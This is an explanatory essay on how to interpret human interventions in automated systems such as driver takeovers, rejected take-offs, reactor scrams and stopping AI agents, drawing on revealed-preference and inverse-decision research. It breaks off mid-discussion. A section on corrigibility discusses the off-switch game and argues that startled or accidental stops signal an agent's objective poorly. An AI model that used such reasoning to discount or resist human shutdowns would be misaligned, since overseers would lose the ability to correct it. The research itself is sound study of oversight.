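# What an operator's intervention reveals about their preferences

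## Operators, interventions and preferences

Many machines now act on their own for long stretches while a person watches and can step in. Examples include aircraft autopilots, driver-assistance systems, automated chemical plants and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user). People sometimes step in because they dislike what the machine is doing. They also step in because they have misread the situation, because a rule requires it, or because something startled them, so an observer can easily mistake an intervention for a sign of dislike.

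When a driver on a country road brakes in a car that controls its own speed, a sensor on the brake pedal records much the same thing whatever the reason. The car may have been going into a bend faster than the driver likes. The driver may have mistaken a shadow for a dog, or a lorry's horn may have made the driver's foot jerk. There may be a red light ahead, and since some of these systems do not react to red lights, braking there is the driver's job. The driver may have decided weeks ago that the system is no good in bends, and now brakes in all of them whatever the car is doing. A driver who is looking for a turning while a passenger talks may slow down to get time to think. Some drivers mean to press the accelerator and hit the brake by mistake.

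Drivers report reasons as mixed as these. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta about whether and why they switched the systems off. Many expected the car to fail, or disliked something it had just done, such as jerking the steering wheel or changing lanes needlessly. Others were stressed or in a hurry, or enjoyed driving themselves. Some acted for other people's sake, because a passenger was uneasy or a driver behind was getting angry. Some switched the system off by accident, by turning the wheel too hard, and others could give no reason. Nordhoff recruited in online Tesla communities, 91% of the respondents were men, and all answered from memory, so the interviews are better evidence for the range of reasons than for how common each one is.

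### Who steps in, and how

An operator is a person who supervises a machine and can step in, such as a pilot, a driver, a control-room worker or the user of an AI agent. An intervention is any act by which the operator stops, overrides or corrects a machine that is acting on its own. In a takeover, the operator assumes direct control, either on their own initiative or after a prompt from the machine. A driver who raises the car's set speed by 5 km/h has intervened without taking over. In an emergency stop, the operator tries to end the whole activity at once, as when a pilot rejects a take-off or a reactor operator shuts the reactor down by hand. An alarm response is whatever the operator does after a warning, including nothing. It is often an intervention, but because the warning prompted it, it may reveal more about the operator's opinion of the alarm than of the process.

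Supervision differs a good deal between workplaces. In a cruising airliner, the autopilot holds the height, heading and speed that the pilots have selected. The pilots check the instruments against what they expect, and either of them can disconnect the autopilot with a button on the controls. Written procedures determine many of their interventions in advance. In the control room of a power station or chemical plant, automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and levels steady while operators watch displays and lists of alarms. The operators can switch a single controller to manual or shut down the whole unit, and a separate protection system can shut it down without them.

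The demands on a driver depend on the car's level of automation, for which the Society of Automotive Engineers has a standard scale. At level 1 the car handles either speed or steering, and at level 2 it handles both. *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, by Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, explains that a driver at level 2 must still supervise the system and scan the road for hazards, whereas a driver at level 3 may do other things as long as they can take over when the car requests it. The paper sorts takeovers by who starts them and by whether they are optional or mandatory. Skipping an optional takeover does no harm, while missing a mandatory one leads to a dangerous situation or a crash. Most laboratory work has dealt with takeovers that the car requests, which reveal little about the driver's approval because the driver has hardly any choice.

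Takeovers that drivers start themselves are more common in real traffic, and harder to read. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, lent cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting. The cars had a level 1 system that sets the speed from map data on speed limits and bends, and that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Every driving system has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to work, and for this one the domain excludes all other dealings with traffic. Red lights and giving way are up to the driver. The researchers distinguish three reasons for stepping in:

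- The car has left its operational design domain, so the driver has to act.
- The map or the sensors have supplied wrong information.
- The system is working as intended, and the driver wants something else.

Only a driver who intervenes for the last of these reasons disagrees with the design. A driver who brakes at a red light may be content with the system. When the map has the wrong speed limit, the driver and the designers want the same thing, but the car has failed to do it.

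Earlier researchers had tried to infer drivers' reasons from vehicle data alone, with ambiguous results, so Schwager's team asked drivers to speak their reason into a smartphone after each intervention. One driver pressed the accelerator in the second of two bends and explained that the car had been too slow there. The researchers could then label the event as a personal preference for a higher speed, which the pedal and speed signals alone would not have justified.

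Hard braking shows how far those signals can mislead. In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) analysed 739 takeovers by sixteen drivers, eight using Cadillac's Super Cruise and eight using Tesla's Autopilot. They used a computer to group the takeovers by how the car moved in the ten seconds afterwards. In one group, the drivers braked sharply from close to motorway speed, mostly to get ready for something they could see coming, although such braking looks like alarm or annoyance. The ten seconds before these takeovers resembled those before the calmest ones, with a wide gap to the car ahead and little change of speed. Where a motorway exit followed within a minute of a takeover from Super Cruise, it came on average 14.5 seconds after a braking takeover and 30.1 seconds after a calm one. Where there was no exit, slow traffic was often coming up.

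Some takeovers in the same data do seem to be objections to the system's driving. Some drivers took over from Super Cruise and accelerated hard just after it had slowed the car markedly behind another vehicle. Yang and colleagues suggest that these drivers did not want to slow down. Nobody asked the drivers, though, so both readings are inferences from the circumstances.

### Commands, beliefs, preferences and judgements

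An operator can express up to four things by intervening. The intervention nearly always includes a command about what the machine should do now, such as slow down or stop. The operator may also be expressing a belief about the world, such as that there is a dog in the road. They may be expressing a preference, meaning that they rank one outcome above another after taking into account everything they care about. They may also be expressing a judgement of how well the machine does its work.

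An operator can easily give a command that their preferences did not require. A driver who brakes because they mistake a shadow for a dog gives a clear command based on a false belief. They wanted the car to avoid hitting dogs all along, and it was already doing so. A driver who brakes in every bend out of distrust is expressing a judgement about the car, and may have no objection to its speed in a particular bend. A driver whose foot slips onto the brake gives a command without meaning to, and that command reveals neither a preference nor a judgement.

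Most observers want to find disapproval, which is the operator's preference, given what they know, that the machine had acted differently. A driver who sees a dog that isn't there does want the car to have braked for a moment, but this isn't disapproval, because the driver doesn't know there is a dog, and the wish goes away when the driver realizes the mistake. A driver who finds the car too fast in a bend can still find it too fast after looking at the empty road and learning every relevant fact about it.

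Even real disapproval does not show exactly what the operator would have preferred. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver approaching two lower speed limits in succession. The system began to slow down, and the driver pressed the accelerator. It slowed again each time the driver let go, and the driver pressed the pedal four times in all. A system that copied the recording would accelerate four times on the same stretch of road, but the driver had asked, in a note made at the time, for it to slow down later and more smoothly.

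People correct late because they need time to react, and then they tend to correct too much. The researchers' learning method is designed to undo both errors. It first stretches each correction backwards along the road. If *d* is a point in the correction and *d*ₙ is its end, the new position is *d*′ = *d* − 0.5(*d*ₙ − *d*), so the end stays put and the start moves back by half the length of the correction, up to a limit of three seconds' driving. The method then adjusts the speeds to avoid a jump where the stretched correction begins, averages the result with the system's own planned speed, and smooths the curve. The researchers chose 0.5 after looking over earlier recordings, and they call the outcome an approximation of what the driver wants. The approximation seems useful, since satisfaction rose and interventions became less frequent among 43 people in a driving simulator.

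### Revealed preference and the trouble with it

Economists have long tried to infer what people want from what they do. Paul Samuelson began the study of revealed preference in 1938. Utility, or how much a person values something, seemed impossible to measure, and Samuelson hoped to do without it and work only from visible choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces how the programme ended up supplying tools for working with utility, the concept it was supposed to remove. By 1967 Sydney Afriat had shown how to construct a utility function, which gives each option a numerical score, from a finite list of choices.

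The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simplest rule. For a given person, option X is at least as good as option Y if the person chose X from a set of options that also contained Y. The choices must also be consistent, so someone who picks X when Y is available must not pick Y over X on another occasion when both are available.

If a driver brakes when they could have let the car carry on, the rule implies that they considered braking at least as good. That is hard to deny, unless the driver's foot slipped and they made no choice. But this ranks two acts, and a machine that will learn from the driver needs a ranking of outcomes. Inferring that ranking requires knowing what the driver thought each act would lead to.

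That is the standard objection. In *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), Hausman argues that preferences are states of mind that determine choices only in combination with beliefs, and that economists rely on this notion in practice even when they say that preference is nothing more than choice. He had already argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that economists should abandon the idea of revealed preference because it is unclear. Beck illustrates the objection with an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will do badly at predicting Sam's next meal. The driver who brakes for a shadow is also acting on a false belief.

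The intervention also doesn't show how much it was due to the operator's beliefs and how much to their desires. A driver who is nearly certain there is a dog in the road and a driver who barely suspects one but dreads hitting it will both brake. How likely a hazard must seem before stopping is worthwhile depends on what is at stake.

Another complaint is that a choice does not reveal its motive. Amartya Sen, who examined how behaviour relates to preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), made famous the case of the last apple. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* uses it to show what goes wrong when economists look only at whether choices are consistent. A guest who would like the last apple in a basket leaves it out of politeness, but takes it if the basket also holds an orange. By the economists' rule the guest looks inconsistent, although the guest's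 liking for apples never changed. Nordhoff's drivers who switched the system off for an uneasy passenger are rather like this guest. They preferred to have it off on that trip, with that passenger. A car that treated the choice as the driver's own taste would wrongly predict what the driver wants on the next solo drive.

Defenders of revealed preference reply that they can write the belief into the description of the option, so that the driver reveals a preference for braking *when there seems to be a dog*. In Thoma's version, economists need to know what people believe about their options but can ignore their motives. Beck answers that an economist still has to decide which of those beliefs belong in the description, and can only do so by finding out which ones make a difference to the person, which is information about motives. Beck's argument seems stronger. But the dispute hardly matters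 for someone building a supervised machine, because on either view the observer needs to know what the driver believed, and the pedal sensor cannot measure that.

Collecting more data helps only if the data cover the right situations. In another example Beck borrows from Thoma, a person drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. An observer who has seen only ordinary days will score coffee above tea. That score fits every observation but wrongly predicts coffee on the morning of a meeting. A car that has recorded its driver's corrections only on a solitary commute has the same kind of gap in its data.

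### Why the question matters for a corrigible agent

A corrigible agent lets people stop or correct it and does not resist or evade their attempts. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. Under these conditions, the agent also does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break.

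Such an agent has to act on an intervention, and it may also learn from it. The ordinary Porsche system only acts. When the driver brakes for any reason, it switches off until the driver turns it on again. It keeps no record, so a driver who dislikes its speed in a particular bend has to correct it on every drive. The experimental version also gives way to the pedals, but it then changes its plan for the next drive, so a mistake about the reason for an intervention affects how it drives later. If the driver brakes for a red light and the system treats this as a dislike of the speed, it will slow down the next day even if the light is green. Schwager and colleagues therefore want a filter that passes on only voluntary interventions made inside the operational design domain. In the simulator they could leave the filter out, because the route never took the car outside that domain.

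The reason for an intervention may matter even before any learning starts if the agent can choose whether to give way. In the off-switch game, a mathematical model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an agent tries to serve a person without being sure what the person wants. It does best to let the person switch it off, because that decision is evidence that stopping is better. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that this need not hold when information is partial. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the result also weakens if the person's interventions are not rational enough to signal the agent's objective, and a startled or accidental press of the button is a poor signal. Other proposals, including the one in *Corrigibility Transformation*, aim for agents that would accept correction whatever goal they started with.

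## Emergency stops, the operator's beliefs and the stakes

An operator may make an emergency stop even when they think the machine is probably doing fine, because the unlikely bad outcome would be so harmful. So an emergency stop is not necessarily a strong objection to what the machine is doing, though it looks like one. A few lines of algebra show when stopping makes sense.

### The stopping threshold

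Suppose an operator must either stop a machine or let it run, and thinks that letting it run will lead to harm with probability *p*. If the operator stops the machine when there was no danger, the loss is *c*, perhaps in time or output. If they let it run and the harm happens, the loss is *d*. For now, assume that a stop always prevents the harm and that a justified stop causes no loss.

Carrying on has an expected cost of *pd*. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, since the stop is needless with probability 1 − *p*. The operator does better to stop when *pd* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

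*p* > *c*/(*c* + *d*).

If *c* = 1 and *d* = 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. An operator who thinks the machine's action is 98% likely to be fine puts the probability of harm at 2%, which is above the threshold, so they stop it. If they judge risks accurately, 98 of every 100 stops they make at this level of risk will be needless. They would still be right to make all 100, because the needless stops lose 98 units in total, while the other two prevent a loss of 198. Someone who saw only the outcomes might think this operator is nervous and nearly always wrong.

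The operator disapproves of the 2% risk but may have no complaint about the machine's goal or methods, so the stop doesn't show that they dislike what the machine was trying to do. If someone could show them that the risk was zero, they would let it carry on.

Beliefs and values can each change the decision while the other stays fixed. Here are four operators who face the same machine:

| Operator | Cost of a needless stop | Cost of unprevented harm | Threshold | Believed probability of harm | Decision |
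|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 99 | 1% | 2% | Stops |
| B | 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.5% | Carries on |
| C | 1 | 19 | 5% | 2% | Carries on |
| D | 1 | 19 | 5% | 8% | Stops |

A and B have the same values and disagree only about the facts. A and C agree about the facts, but A minds the harm about five times as much. D minds the harm far less than A does, but also stops because D thinks it more likely. An observer who sees a stop learns that the operator's *p* was above the operator's threshold, which is consistent with many combinations of belief and value.

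The assumption that a stop always prevents the harm is often false. Let *s* be the loss that remains when the operator stops and the danger is real. The expected loss from stopping becomes (1 − *p*)*c* + *ps*, and the threshold becomes *c*/(*c* + *d* − *s*), as long as *s* is smaller than *d*. The operator therefore needs a much stronger suspicion to justify a stop that does little good. With *c* = 1, *d* = 99 and *s* = 90, the operator should wait until the probability of harm reaches 10%.

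### Rejected take-offs

Pilots face this choice on every take-off. They can still reject the take-off and brake while the aircraft is accelerating, but this becomes more dangerous as the aircraft gains speed and the runway runs out. Pilots usually fly the take-off by hand, so when they reject one they are seldom objecting to a machine's decision. Their decision depends mostly on what they believe and what is at stake, which makes these stops a good test of the rule.

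Before each take-off the crew work out a speed called V1. According to *Rejected Takeoff*, an entry in the online aviation-safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, an airliner should be able to stop safely if the pilot decides to stop at or below V1. Above V1 the crew should normally continue, even with a failed engine, because the aircraft should still be able to climb away. They should stop only if they have strong reason to believe it will not fly.

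The grounds for stopping narrow well before V1. Most manufacturers set the threshold at 80 or 100 knots. Below that speed, pilots should stop for a system failure, a burst tyre, or an unusual noise or vibration, according to training slides from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. Above it, they should stop only for an engine failure, a fire, or an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly.

These rules follow the stopping threshold closely. A needless stop from 60 knots delays the flight by a few minutes, so *c* is small and a slight suspicion is enough. A needless stop from 140 knots may end beyond the runway, so *c* is large, and since even a justified stop may end there, *s* is large too. A pilot who hears the same odd noise at both speeds, and makes the same guess about its cause, should stop at 60 knots and carry on at 140, even though their preferences are the same. Many modern aircraft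 also suppress minor warnings during the fast part of the take-off, so the crew has fewer warnings to misread.

*Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen* (2010), by van Es of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, covers 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew of a jet or turboprop began to stop after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft did not stop on the runway. The rate of these accidents and incidents fell by about 25% after the industry, led by Boeing, released a training aid on the subject in 1993, though better engines, better tyres and the suppression of minor warnings may also have contributed.

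The quality of the decisions hardly changed. With hindsight, van Es judged 51% of the decisions to stop wrong in the years up to 1993, and 44% in the years after. The drop is partly due to a rise in the share of cases that van Es could not classify, from 16% to 24%. If we leave those cases out, the percentages imply that 32 of 53 decisions (60%) were wrong in the earlier period and 32 of 55 (58%) in the later one.

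Yet most of the pilots had thought they were right. On 20 March 1993 a Boeing 747 was about to take off from Frankfurt when there was a loud bang and the aircraft swung to the left. The captain took control and tried to stop from 177 knots, above V1, and had to steer onto soft ground to avoid the landing-system equipment beyond the runway. One engine had sucked in a buzzard, but the captain had just seen two buzzards over the runway and believed they had damaged two engines. Van Es gives the failure of several engines as an example of a condition that makes an aircraft unsafe to fly, so the rule would have allowed the stop if the captain had been right. The captain wanted the same thing as the people who wrote the rule, but was wrong about how many engines still worked.

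In another take-off from Frankfurt, a bang and severe vibration came even later, and the captain concluded that the aircraft was not safe to fly. This time it stopped on the runway. A tyre had burst, and pieces of it had gone through the casing around an engine's fan. The captain said afterwards that they had never felt such strong vibration. On that evidence, the captain's estimate of the danger was far too high, but it is hard to see how they could have made a better one in a second or two.

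Van Es thinks pilots make wrong decisions partly because they have too little guidance. For an engine failure, they can compare the instruments with a prepared rule. But more than three-quarters of the stops in both periods had other causes, such as a burst tyre or a wrong flap setting, and pilots have little guidance on, for example, how much vibration makes an aircraft unflyable. This can't be the whole explanation, because engine trouble and engine warnings were still the most common reason for the stops that van Es judged wrong, at 50% in the earlier period and 31% in the later one. Many of the hard cases combined an engine failure with something else, such as heavy vibration.

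This suggests that the pilots and the people who later judged them disagreed much more about the facts than about what matters. The evidence isn't conclusive. A captain who has just run an aircraft off the end of a runway has good reason to say that it seemed unflyable. Another captain might have thought the aircraft would probably fly, but dreaded taking a damaged one into the air. And a loud bang can startle a pilot into braking before they form any belief. The flight recorder data would look much the same in all three cases.

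A decision that looks wrong in hindsight may still have been a good one. Suppose a captain's threshold for stopping is a 30% chance that the aircraft won't fly, and the captain puts the chance at 40%. The captain should stop, and if the estimate is accurate, 60% of such stops will turn out to have been needless. We would therefore expect many needless stops both from pilots who overreact and from pilots who weigh the risks well but have poor information.

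The moment of braking can also mislead about when the pilot decided to stop. In 17% of the earlier cases and 11% of the later ones, the pilot made the decision before V1 but began stopping only after it. An airliner typically gains 3 to 6 knots a second, so a three-second delay can add as much as 18 knots. In a simulator study that Qantas ran in 1970, pilots who did not know that an engine was about to fail took more than four seconds to act on the first call in 17% of cases. A pilot who began stopping after V1 may therefore have made the decision the rule required at the time.

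The most serious limitation is that van Es included only stops that ended in an accident or a serious incident. If a crew stopped after V1 and came safely to a halt with runway to spare, the sample would usually omit their stop, whether it was needless or had saved everyone on board. So the figures of 51% and 44% describe the stops that ended badly, and the share of mistakes among all stops after V1 could be higher or lower. The sample also omits take-offs that crews should have stopped but didn't.

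Ordinary rejected take-offs are quite different. By van Es's figures, pilots reject about one take-off in 1,800, and almost 90% of those rejections happen below 100 knots. According to the ICAO slides, 2% happen above 120 knots, which would be roughly one take-off in 90,000, but most of the overrun accidents come from this small group. The slides also describe 97 accidents and incidents, and class 52% of them as avoidable if the crew had continued. That is close to van Es's figure but gives it little independent support, since these cases were also selected because something had gone wrong.

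Simulators avoid this problem because researchers can see every decision, not only those that end with the aircraft off the runway. Roberson and Shontz (1992), in *A Study of Decision Making and Performance in Rejected Takeoffs*, put 24 Boeing instructors and 24 airline pilots through eight situations in which they had to decide near V1 whether to stop. According to van Es, the aircraft had the least runway left when the first officer both called for the stop and carried it out. Only six runs tested that arrangement, and an experienced Boeing captain played the first officer. Boeing recommended that the captain call and perform every rejected take-off, and became more confident in this advice after testing a large group of real airline crews. Many operating manuals now include this advice.

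### Stops that a rule requires

At an airline that follows this advice, a first officer who is sure that the take-off should stop may have no authority to stop it. Airlines also set different speeds below which crews must stop for any warning, ranging from 70 to 100 knots according to van Es. If two pilots see the same minor warning at 90 knots and take the same view of it, the one whose airline sets the limit at 80 knots will carry on and the one whose airline sets it at 100 will stop. An observer who didn't know the airlines' rules would probably conclude that one pilot was more cautious than the other.

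Nuclear power stations provide clearer examples, because American plants must report their emergency shutdowns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), usually with a reason. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines such a shutdown, called a scram or reactor trip, as an operator or the protection system suddenly shutting down a reactor, usually by rapidly inserting control rods.

At 3:03 a.m. on 26 February 2026, operators at the Hatch plant in Georgia manually shut down Unit 1, which was starting up and had reached 1% of full power. According to the plant's account in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 27, 2026* (2026), they did so "as required by procedure" because some equipment outside the reactor was not responding as expected. The shutdown went normally and did not affect anyone's safety.

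The people who wrote that procedure had decided long before that, in conditions like these, the risk of carrying on was worse than a needless shutdown. In effect they chose the threshold, and the operator only had to judge whether the conditions applied. The operator may have agreed with them, or may have thought the shutdown was a waste of a night's work. The report is consistent with either attitude. It shows little more than that the operator believed the procedure applied and preferred following it to whatever would come of ignoring it.

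Even the rule-makers' preference is for having the rule, with all the stops it will cause over the years, rather than for any particular stop. People often write a simple rule so that nobody has to make a fine judgement in the middle of the night, and they accept that it will sometimes require a stop they would consider pointless. Anyone who wanted to know what they thought of the Hatch shutdown would have to ask them.

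Other reports give the state of the plant as the reason. In the NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 15, 2026* (2026), a control element (one of the devices that regulate the reaction) dropped to the bottom of the core during start-up. Two minutes later the operators shut the reactor down by hand to stabilize the plant. In the NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 30, 2025* (2025), operators shut down a reactor running at 93% power because a leak from a pump line was making conditions in the containment building worse. These shutdowns may not have been the operators' own decisions, because plants write such notices to meet a legal duty to report within four hours and may not mention a procedure even where one applied.

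Manual shutdowns are common. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, the trade website NukeWorker's running count of shutdowns in the NRC's records, lists 779 between January 2011 and November 2026. Operators started 315, or about 40%, and protection systems started the other 464. The count does not separate manual shutdowns that a procedure required from those that an operator chose, so it does not measure how often operators disapproved of how a plant was running.

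According to the same records, reactors in the last five years have taken about 11 days on average to return to nearly full power after a shutdown, though plants presumably spend some of that time repairing whatever went wrong. A needless stop from full power therefore means losing a lot of output. At Hatch, the reactor was at 1% power, so there was much less output to lose.

A shutdown may prevent very great harm, so both rule-makers and operators should stop reactors well before they are in serious trouble. The causes of shutdowns fit this expectation. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, sorted the events behind unplanned shutdowns by cause. In 2022, 34 of the 41 events were faults that did not directly affect the plant's ability to remove the heat a reactor keeps producing after it stops. These figures combine automatic and manual shutdowns,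 so they mostly reflect the caution of designers and rule-makers, and only partly that of the operators on shift.

An operator who goes against a strong rule reveals more than one who follows it. A captain who brakes after V1 has trained for years to continue the takeoff. Unless they reacted without thinking, they must have had a powerful reason, either a firm belief that the aircraft would not fly or an unusually strong aversion to the risk that it wouldn't. A shutdown that every competent operator would have carried out because the manual required it hardly distinguishes one operator's preferences from another's.

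### Recovering the trade-off from many decisions

A single voluntary stop puts a loose limit on the operator's values. If we know that an operator stopped when they thought the probability of harm was 2%, their threshold for stopping must be 2% or lower, and they must consider the harm at least 49 times as bad as a needless stop. A long record of decisions can narrow the estimate much further. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out when such a record is enough to show how a person weighs the two kinds of mistake, and how long it has to be. The general approach is called inverse decision theory because it works backwards from people's choices to their values.

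Their main example is an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can err by treating someone who isn't having one or by not treating someone who is. Laidlaw and Russell show that the losses from all the possible outcomes can be reduced to one number between 0 and 1. This number, which we can call *t*, is both the relative loss from an unnecessary treatment and the probability of a heart attack above which the doctor should treat the patient. It is the same threshold as *c*/(*c* + *d*).

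To estimate *t*, the observer works out each patient's probability of a heart attack from what the doctor could see, sorts the cases by that probability, and looks for the point where the doctor switches from sending people home to treating them. The same method would work for an operator with a stop button. If the operator always carried on at risks of 0.8% or less and always stopped at 1.2% or more, *t* would lie between those figures, and the operator would consider the harm between 82 and 124 times as bad as a needless stop.

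The number of decisions this takes depends on how often the operator faces a risk close to the threshold. Suppose we want an estimate within ε of the true *t* and accept a probability δ of being wrong. Let *b* be the chance that a decision involves a risk within ε above the threshold, and suppose a risk within ε below it is at least as likely. Then ln(2/δ)/*b* decisions are enough. For 95% confidence, ln(2/δ) is about 3.7. If one decision in 200 falls just above the threshold and one in 200 just below it, about 740 decisions are enough. If only one in 10,000 falls on each side, the number rises to about 37,000. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

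This rules out many of the cases that people would most like to interpret. Van Es estimates that a long-haul pilot rejects a take-off about once in 25 years. The pilot decides whether to continue on every take-off, but on nearly all of them nothing is wrong and the risk is far below the threshold for stopping. A whole career would not contain enough close decisions to reveal how a pilot weighs an overrun against a crash. A safety driver in a test car, who decides many times a day whether to brake, is a much better subject.

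Stops in obvious emergencies don't help reveal an operator's preferences either. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the right decision is always certain, no amount of data will reveal the decision-maker's trade-offs. In their example, a traveller may have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test was negative, so that decision reveals nothing about how anyone weighs freedom against public health. People will disagree about a traveller with some of the symptoms and no test result, so their decisions reveal something about their values. Similarly, everyone shuts down a reactor that is plainly failing, so we can learn how operators' values differ only from the stops they hesitate over and could disagree about.

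The result depends on some strong conditions, however:

- The observer must know how probable the harm was, given everything the operator could see.
- The operator must face enough risks close to the threshold, on both sides of it.
- The operator must choose so as to minimise expected cost, and must weigh the two mistakes in the same way throughout.

Laidlaw and Russell relax the last of these conditions a little. They allow for a hurried doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best possible use of them. If the observer knows that the doctor ignores everything else, the estimate takes about as many decisions as before. If the observer doesn't know what the doctor ignores, the method can still work under further technical conditions, but the number of decisions it needs grows with the square of the precision. They also acknowledge that observers rarely know the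 true probabilities in practice, and that real people may not minimise expected loss.

For interventions, the condition about probabilities is probably the hardest to meet. An observer could perhaps work out how likely the 747 at Frankfurt was to fail to fly after the bang, but the captain acted on a belief about two buzzards, and no instrument had recorded that belief.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

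In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn without any such conditions. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a planner *P*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then *P*(*R*) = π. The observer sees π and wants to know *R*.

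Their first result is that any reward function whatever is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line: for any *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. Take an operator who presses the stop button whenever a gauge passes a red line. All of these descriptions fit:

- The operator wants to avoid accidents and is good at avoiding them.
- The operator wants accidents, but is so bad at getting what they want that they always do the opposite of what would cause one.
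- The operator wants nothing in particular and presses the button out of habit.
- The operator wants to press the button at exactly the moments when they do press it, and succeeds every time.

More data will not help to choose between these, because they all predict every press of the button. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and the observer still cannot tell what the person wants. For any plan an agent might follow to serve this person, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make it a bad plan, with a shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

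Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with problems like this, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. A habit with no goal behind it is about as simple as an explanation can be, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The accident-lover is about as simple as the accident-avoider, because a program can turn one into the other by reversing both the goal and the planner.

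They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than these silly ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail, and biases are oddly specific. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people were willing to pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support this conjecture with examples but do not prove it. The rest of the argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was very short.

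Laidlaw and Russell recover a person's trade-off exactly from decisions and probabilities alone. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because Laidlaw and Russell make assumptions about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann do not. In their basic case, the person minimises expected cost, so the observer already knows *P* and only has to find *R*. They also assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which rules out the accident-lover. Laidlaw and Russell point out that, in general, no one can learn the preferences of a person who decides badly. Their special cases are exceptions because they specify how the person decides badly.

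A vaguer assumption, such as that operators' decisions are only slightly worse than the best possible ones, would not be enough. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer who knows only this cannot determine the trade-off, even with unlimited data. Revealed-preference theory and the off-switch game also depend on assumptions about how rational the person is.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where others are being foolish, which would be impossible if they had only behaviour to go by. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore hope that a few well-chosen assumptions, together with plenty of data, will be enough to solve the problem.

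The proof can seem like a trick because nobody would seriously believe in an operator who longs for accidents and always fails to cause them. But the same problem arises between explanations that are both quite believable. An operator whose threshold is 10% considers the harm nine times as bad as a needless stop. If this operator thinks every risk is ten times as great as it really is, they will start to press the button when the true risk reaches 1%. An operator who judges risks perfectly and considers the harm 99 times as bad as a needless stop will do the same, so the two operators' records would look identical however long anyone watched them.

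Yet the two operators need different things from the machine. The one who overestimates risk would benefit from accurate figures on the display, and would then let the machine do much of what they now interrupt. The one who judges risks perfectly doesn't need new figures, but would want a machine that took fewer chances. To tell the two apart, the designer needs evidence other than the stops, such as what the operator could see at the time or how likely they say the harm was.

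## Disapproval in corrections by drivers and users of AI agents

When a driver adjusts a car's speed or a programmer interrupts an AI agent, the correction is usually easier to interpret than an emergency stop. People make such corrections often, when they are in little danger, and can usually explain why.

### When a correction is good evidence

A correction is good evidence of disapproval when four things are true of the operator:

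- They saw what the machine did. A user who stops an agent without looking at its work can't be objecting to any particular step.
- They understood it. Someone who sees an agent delete a file may not know that it made a copy first.
- They had time to decide, so the act was not a reflex.
- They acted to change the behaviour, and not because they were leaving the motorway or going to lunch.

An intervention is stronger evidence of disapproval when the operator saw the behaviour, understood it, had time to think, and acted in order to change it. An operator who saw and understood the behaviour is less likely to have been mistaken about it, and one who had time to think is less likely to have reacted because they were startled. The last condition excludes people who stepped in for an unrelated purpose. An operator who doesn't meet all four conditions may still disapprove, but an observer has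 less reason to think so.

Even when all four hold, the operator may want different things. Suppose someone stops an AI agent that is booking a train for them. The agent may have picked the 6 a.m. train, and the person hates early starts. It may have picked a train from Leeds because it had an old address, when the person now lives in York. Or the person may have just heard that their meeting has moved to Thursday, so a booking that suited them a minute ago is now useless.

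All three people pressed the same button, but for different reasons. The person who hates early starts dislikes the agent's choice and will dislike it again next month. The person in York wants what the agent was trying to provide and will have no complaint once it has the right address. The person with the new meeting date now wants something different, and may think the agent was doing well.

### Commuters who explained every correction

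The commuting study by Schwager and colleagues, in which Porsche employees spoke their reasons into a smartphone, nearly meets all four conditions. The drivers had to watch the road throughout because the car controlled only its speed. The researchers also chose people who already knew the system and had a regular route to work. In earlier trials, drivers new to the system had used it cautiously and corrected things they didn't like only after getting used to it.

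After each intervention, the driver was supposed to describe what they had done, the situation, why they had stepped in and, if the reason was personal preference, what they would have liked instead. The researchers turned these notes into labels by hand. When a note was missing or incomplete, they worked out the reason from the car's signals if it was obvious, and otherwise marked it as unknown.

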